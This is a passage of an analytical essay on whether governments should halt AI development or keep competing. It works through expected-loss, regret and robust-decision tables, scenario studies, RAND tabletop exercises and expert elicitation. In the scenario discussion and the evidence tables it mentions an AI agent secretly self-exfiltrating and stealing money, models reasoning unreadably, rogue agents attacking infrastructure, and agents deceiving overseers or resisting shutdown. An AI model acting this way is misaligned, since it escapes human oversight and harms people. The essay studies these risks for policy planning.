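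Changing only the figure for competition would give a break-even probability of 0.83, but this would be a mistake, because whatever makes AI easier for an American company to control should also help the engineers in a secret project. The mistake would lead someone who thought a halt had a 75% chance of holding to choose competition instead of prevention. The figure of 5 for a successful halt may also need correcting, since part of it is remaining risk from AI. If that figure fell to 4, the break-even probability would be 0.67.

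Other changes to the original example have very different effects:

| Change | Competition | Halt holds | Halt fails | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 5 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Rival dominance is as bad as loss of control | 35 | 5 | 75 | 0.57 |
| Rival dominance does no harm | 15 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 |
| A successful halt costs three times as much | 21 | 15 | 40 | 0.76 |
| A failed halt is no more likely than competition to end in loss of control | 21 | 5 | 30 | 0.36 |

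In this example, the choice of strategy hardly depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be, though people argue fiercely about that, because near the break-even point a rival is about as likely to win under either strategy. It matters more if the leader is well ahead. With only a 5% chance of rival dominance under competition, treating dominance as being as bad as loss of control raises the break-even probability from 0.67 to 0.79.

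If other countries detect cheating on a halt early and don't panic, its failure may leave the world little worse off than if countries had competed all along. Inspections can therefore strengthen the case for prevention as much by making failure less dangerous as by making it less likely.

A halt can hold or fail only after governments agree to it. If the United States keeps developing AI while it negotiates and the talks collapse, its expected loss is still 21, so a low chance of agreement is no reason not to try. If the attempt adds 1 to the expected loss, perhaps through leaked secrets or wasted time, and has only a 20% chance of producing a halt, the break-even probability rises from 0.54 to 0.69. The objection that China would never sign is therefore a fairly weak reason not to negotiate, much weaker than the objection that it would sign and then cheat.

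A single *p* also leaves out how long the halt lasts. If a halt has a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance that it is still in force drops below 0.54 after about 12 years. At 2% a year, that takes about 30 years. A halt that fails after 12 years may have allowed a great deal of safety research, so it shouldn't count as the same loss as one that fails in its first month.

### Rules for doubtful probabilities

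Expected loss is less useful when nobody can defend the probabilities. Another rule, minimax regret, doesn't use them. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. An analyst finds the largest regret each strategy could cause and picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.

In the next example there are three possible worlds:

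| World | Probability | Loss from competition | Loss from prevention | Regret of competition | Regret of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is hard | 0.2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Control is manageable, and the rival is racing | 0.6 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Control is manageable, and the rival is willing to stop | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Competition has the lower expected loss (20, against 29.6 for prevention), but prevention has the lower maximum regret (30, against 40 for competition). Two analysts who agree on every number in the table can therefore recommend opposite strategies if one minimises expected loss and the other uses minimax regret.

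The second result reverses if prevention would lose 55 rather than 40 against a racing rival. Prevention's largest regret then becomes 45, and minimax regret favours competition too. The maximin rule would still favour prevention, since its worst loss, 55, is smaller than the 60 that competition could cause. Even without probabilities, people would still have to debate how bad a broken halt would be.

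Minimax regret also has an obvious defect, because its result would be the same even if the chance that control is hard were one in a million. Few people would accept a halt that required large sacrifices at those odds. Most people would also reject a race if the only reason for it was that a government's preferred probabilities made it look slightly better.

A more practical approach is to calculate how far the probabilities would have to shift to change the choice. In this example, if the two worlds with manageable control keep the same relative probabilities, prevention has the lower expected loss when the chance that control is hard exceeds about 35%. If that chance stays at 20%, prevention is better when the chance of facing a racing rival is below 30%. An analyst who would put the chance that control is hard anywhere between 10% and 50% cannot choose between the strategies on expected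 loss alone.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Scenario planners work out how a policy would do in several different futures instead of relying on one forecast. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, applies this approach to American policy. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman previously built AI systems for the government.

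They start from three uncertainties. AI may progress to superintelligence or reach a plateau at which it is powerful but uneven. Breakthroughs may be easy or hard for others to copy. And China may be racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate what others build. Two possible answers to each give eight worlds, four of them with superintelligence:

| World | Catching up | China | Advice on development |
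|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hard | racing | Consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0"; mutual restraint is possible but fragile |
| 2 | hard | not racing | Keep the lead secure; the United States can afford to slow down by itself |
| 3 | easy | racing | Race defensively and build resilience; danger may make a joint deal more viable |
| 4 | easy | not racing | Holding back is more attractive, but China might race in secret |

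In the four plateau worlds, they put more weight on getting American systems into use at home and abroad. A ban on superintelligence would achieve little, because nobody could build it for a long time anyway. The ban would also do little harm, unless governments enforced it with a training limit so low that it blocked ordinary products.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds even if these are less likely. Officials should know which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if their guess were wrong. They should also have a plan ready for each world.

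The framework is good at exposing hidden assumptions, but it has no axis for whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman would add one, distinguishing beneficial from dangerous superintelligence, if superintelligence were clearly within reach. But anyone choosing between prevention and competition needs that axis now, because winning the race in World 1 is useless without control. It would split each of the four superintelligence worlds in two, making 12 worlds in all.

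The China axis also needs care, because a country that isn't racing may still be unwilling to stop. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence. Their definition of success includes extending American advantages over China, so an analyst working for another country would have to judge the same worlds differently.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used more variables. Its staff began with 25 factors and kept nine that they considered important and reasonably independent. They gave each a yes-or-no test, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine tests have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and later reworked these into five scenarios with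 alternative endings. They chose not to assign probabilities.

The combinations the staff discarded matter as much as the ones they kept, because the numbers of good and bad endings partly reflect that selection. The staff removed arms races in which AI never automates research because they thought AI would not become a security priority without such gains. But governments can race towards automated research and never achieve it, which is one way competition can fail. The staff also left out scenarios in which nobody misuses powerful open models on a large scale. They did not think these scenarios unlikely, but they considered misuse more relevant to policy.

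"Diplomacy", one of the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), shows how a partial halt might go. In 2027 an AI agent secretly copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. The theft is small but frightens governments into cooperating. In 2029 a safety-conscious company asks the United States and China to ban models above a certain capability level, including those used only inside companies. The two governments instead restrict public releases and let internal development continue.

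In the ending "Licensed Utopia", researchers learn to detect deception inside models and then largely solve the alignment problem. A treaty with licences and inspections follows, and its members raise the capability limit as they gain confidence. In "Unstable Pause", new models stop reasoning in readable text, outside safety researchers cannot study them because nobody may release them, and alignment falls behind. In 2031 the American president approves a year-long "controlled pilot" of the most advanced agents. China starts its own within days, and each military treats its pilot as a sprint.

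The two endings differ largely because the story assumes that alignment research succeeds in one and not the other. The scenario is therefore not evidence that such a deal would work. It does show a flaw in limits on release, which can deprive independent researchers of the models they need while companies keep improving them. Neither ending tests a real halt, because internal development continues in both.

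### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for people who cannot agree on how likely each future is. Analysts calculate how a candidate strategy performs under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands. They look for the conditions in which it does badly, change it to handle them better, and repeat. The aim is a strategy that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

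A very small version can use the expected-loss example. Let the chance of losing control under competition be 5%, 15% or 40%, rising after a failed halt to 10%, 25% or 50%. Let a successful halt cost 5 or 15, and let its chance of holding be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The figures for rival dominance stay the same. This gives 18 cases:

| Loss of control under competition | Cost of a successful halt | Loss from competition | Loss from prevention, p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
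|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 11 | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| 5% | 15 | 11 | 22 | 19 | 16 |
| 15% | 5 | 21 | 29.5 | 19 | 8.5 |
| 15% | 15 | 21 | 32.5 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 40% | 5 | 46 | 47 | 29 | 11 |
| 40% | 15 | 46 | 50 | 35 | 20 |

Competition is better in ten cases and prevention in eight, but the count means little because the cases may not be equally likely. The size of the possible mistakes is more informative, since competition is better by at most 11.5, while prevention can be better by as much as 35. Without the 40% cases, however, those maximums are 11.5 and 12.5, so an analyst can tilt the result by choosing which futures to consider.

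Prevention does worse in every case where the halt has only a 0.3 chance of holding. The next step would be to redesign the strategy, for instance by testing inspections first and starting the halt only if they work. Competition does worst when control is hard and a halt would have held, so its supporters would look for ways to stop quickly if control proved hard.

Both changes lead towards the same intermediate plan, in which developers keep building while governments register chips, practise inspections and prepare to halt development if the evidence worsens. Suppose this plan's losses were 30, 14 and 9 in the three worlds of the regret example. Its expected loss would be 16.2 and its largest regret 10, so it would do better than either strategy on both rules. That advantage depends on governments being warned in time to change course. If the warning came too late in the world where control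 is hard, the loss there might be 55 instead of 30. The expected loss would then be 21.2, slightly higher than competition's, and the largest regret would be 35, higher than prevention's.

### What tabletop exercises show

In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of officials or company leaders in an invented crisis and decide what to do. RAND's Day After exercises last two hours, with 10 to 16 players. An expert briefs them, a facilitator leads the discussion, and they advise the American president on how to respond. The crisis then develops, and they decide again. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

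| Exercise | Runs and players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 runs | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; an American company then claims to have AGI and asks for government support |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, officials trace it to uncontrolled AI agents |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic |
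| Shamir and colleagues | 3 runs, 15 to 20 officials each | Ministers face a simulated AI-enabled crisis |

The Robot Insurgency exercise is the most useful for this comparison because it involves both a loss of control and a possible Chinese attack. In the first turn, players did not know whether China or a rogue AI was responsible, and the responses they favored in each case were hard to combine. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to close down networks.

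The players also thought some measures were worth taking whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But many thought that once rogue agents had spread as widely as in the second turn, an effective response might be nearly impossible. If they were right, there is reason to prepare early under either strategy, and relying on a late halt looks risky.

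In Two Moonshots, players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China, unlike those more afraid of falling behind. RAND also found that players' recommendations depended on how they defined AGI, because the definition affected how much time they thought they had. The players' disagreement largely predated the exercise, which shows what they disagreed about but can't show who was right.

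The samples are also small. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Even if all four groups had chosen the same response, fewer than half of similar groups might favour it. With 47% support, all four would choose it one time in 20. RAND uses the exercises mainly to discover which questions and capabilities matter, and leaves judgements about the best policy to later analysis of more runs.

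A moderator's rulings can also decide how an exercise turns out. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the players were soon close to a confrontation between nuclear powers. The ruling may be a reasonable prediction, but it came from the moderator rather than from the Chinese team's actions. With a different ruling, the same players might have concluded that export controls were safe.

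None of these exercises compares a halt with continued competition. A better design would randomly assign similar groups to play either under a treaty or in an open race, then give them all the same ambiguous evidence of a secret data centre. With the moderator's rules fixed in advance, researchers could see whether a treaty makes players calmer or quicker to accuse one another. The results would still only show how people behave in a game, where they don't risk losing a real city or election.

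### Asking experts

Formal expert elicitation can supply probabilities where data are missing. Researchers define an event precisely, ask specialists how likely it is, and record their reasons. They may also include questions with known answers to see whether an expert who claims 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. This reduces the influence of senior and outspoken participants.

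The Centre for Future Generations borrowed parts of this method. It invited 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry, to comment on its draft scenarios in writing and in online discussions. In response to their comments, it added an ending to the arms-race scenario in which the rivalry settles into a long standoff instead of a war. The experts helped improve the scenarios but did not estimate their probabilities. Some could not take part throughout, and several belonged to organisations that write AI scenarios.

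Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for a paper published by OpenAI. A central theme was deep technical uncertainty, which allowed radically different and often incompatible views of how AI would affect security. Interviews like these are good for finding out why people disagree, but averaging the answers works poorly because the result may describe a world that none of the experts expects.

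Published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe rarely give separate figures for prevention and continued competition. A study comparing the two would ask the same experts to estimate the chance of losing control if competition continues, the chance of losing control after a halt fails, and the chance that a rival gains dominance in each case. It would also ask how likely a specific halt with stated inspections is to last ten years. Since experts may be more careful with whichever strategy they consider first, researchers should vary the order.

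How researchers combine the answers can also matter. Suppose one expert puts the chance of losing control under competition at 1% and another at 50%. Their simple average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a failed halt raises the risk in the same proportion as in the first example, the break-even probability is 0.50 using the simple average and 0.60 using the geometric mean. Analysts should also report each expert's result separately, because the two may disagree over a single factual question that someone could investigate.

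### Signs that should change a judgement

An analyst can prepare for new evidence by deciding beforehand what would count. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress at the frontier, how fast others copy new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment. These are sensible choices, but they say little about control or verification. The table below covers more of what the comparison depends on, as seen from Washington:

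| Matter | Evidence for prevention | Evidence for competition |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Agents keep deceiving overseers after developers have fixed the faults behind earlier incidents | Outside testers correctly predict the behaviour of several new models in a row, and serious incidents become rarer |
| Lead | Rivals copy each advance within months despite better security | The lead grows beyond a year, and the leader uses part of it for safety |
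| Rivals | China matches a pause or accepts limits on AI that improves itself | A large secret Chinese project continues while others slow down |
| Verification | Inspectors find most of the clusters that a government hides from them as a test | Inspectors miss them, or dangerous systems turn out to need very few chips |
| Cost of waiting | AI below the proposed limit already provides most of the expected benefits | Benefits stall at the limit, and safety researchers cannot progress without stronger models |

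Some developments would provide reasons both for and against the same strategy. If AI made AI research three times as fast, which is one of the Centre's tests, developers would have less time to understand each new model, and that would favour prevention. But a compute limit would also lose its effect sooner, and a cheater could get further before anyone noticed. Evidence that a small lead in AI brings great military power would also count both for and against competition, because such power increases both the value of winning and the danger of a preventive attack. Counting such evidence on only one side is the same mistake as changing only competition's figures in the first example.

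An event, however dramatic, is strong evidence only if it is much more likely in one world than in another. In the three-world example, the chance that control is hard starts at 20%, and prevention becomes the better choice at about 35%. To raise the probability that far, an event must be 2.2 times as likely if control is hard as if it is manageable.

Suppose that another attack by a swarm of agents has a 90% chance of happening within a year if control is hard and a 60% chance if it is manageable, because companies are careless either way. Such an attack would raise the probability that control is hard from 20% to only 27%. Now suppose that the chance of an agent resisting shutdown within a year, even after its developers have corrected its training, is 30% if control is hard but only 5% if it is manageable. Such resistance would raise the probability that control is hard from 20% to 60%,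 even if the agent did no damage. A year without any resistance would lower it to about 16%.

Governments can also gather more evidence. In the first example, if a halt has a 50% chance of holding, the expected loss is 21 for competition and 22.5 for prevention. If officials could find out in advance whether the halt would hold, they would choose prevention when it would and competition when it wouldn't, and their expected loss would fall to 13. Better evidence could therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 8, more than five times the difference between the two strategies. No trial inspection could predict perfectly whether a halt would hold for years, and a long trial would use up time that a halt might need. But even imperfect evidence could be more useful than further argument about the existing evidence.

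Officials should write down their thresholds before the evidence comes in and set a date for reviewing them. Otherwise, a supporter of competition can dismiss every incident as a fault that developers will soon fix, and a supporter of prevention can dismiss every good test result as an AI hiding its intentions. Each should be able to name a result that would change their mind and could realistically appear before anyone builds superintelligence.
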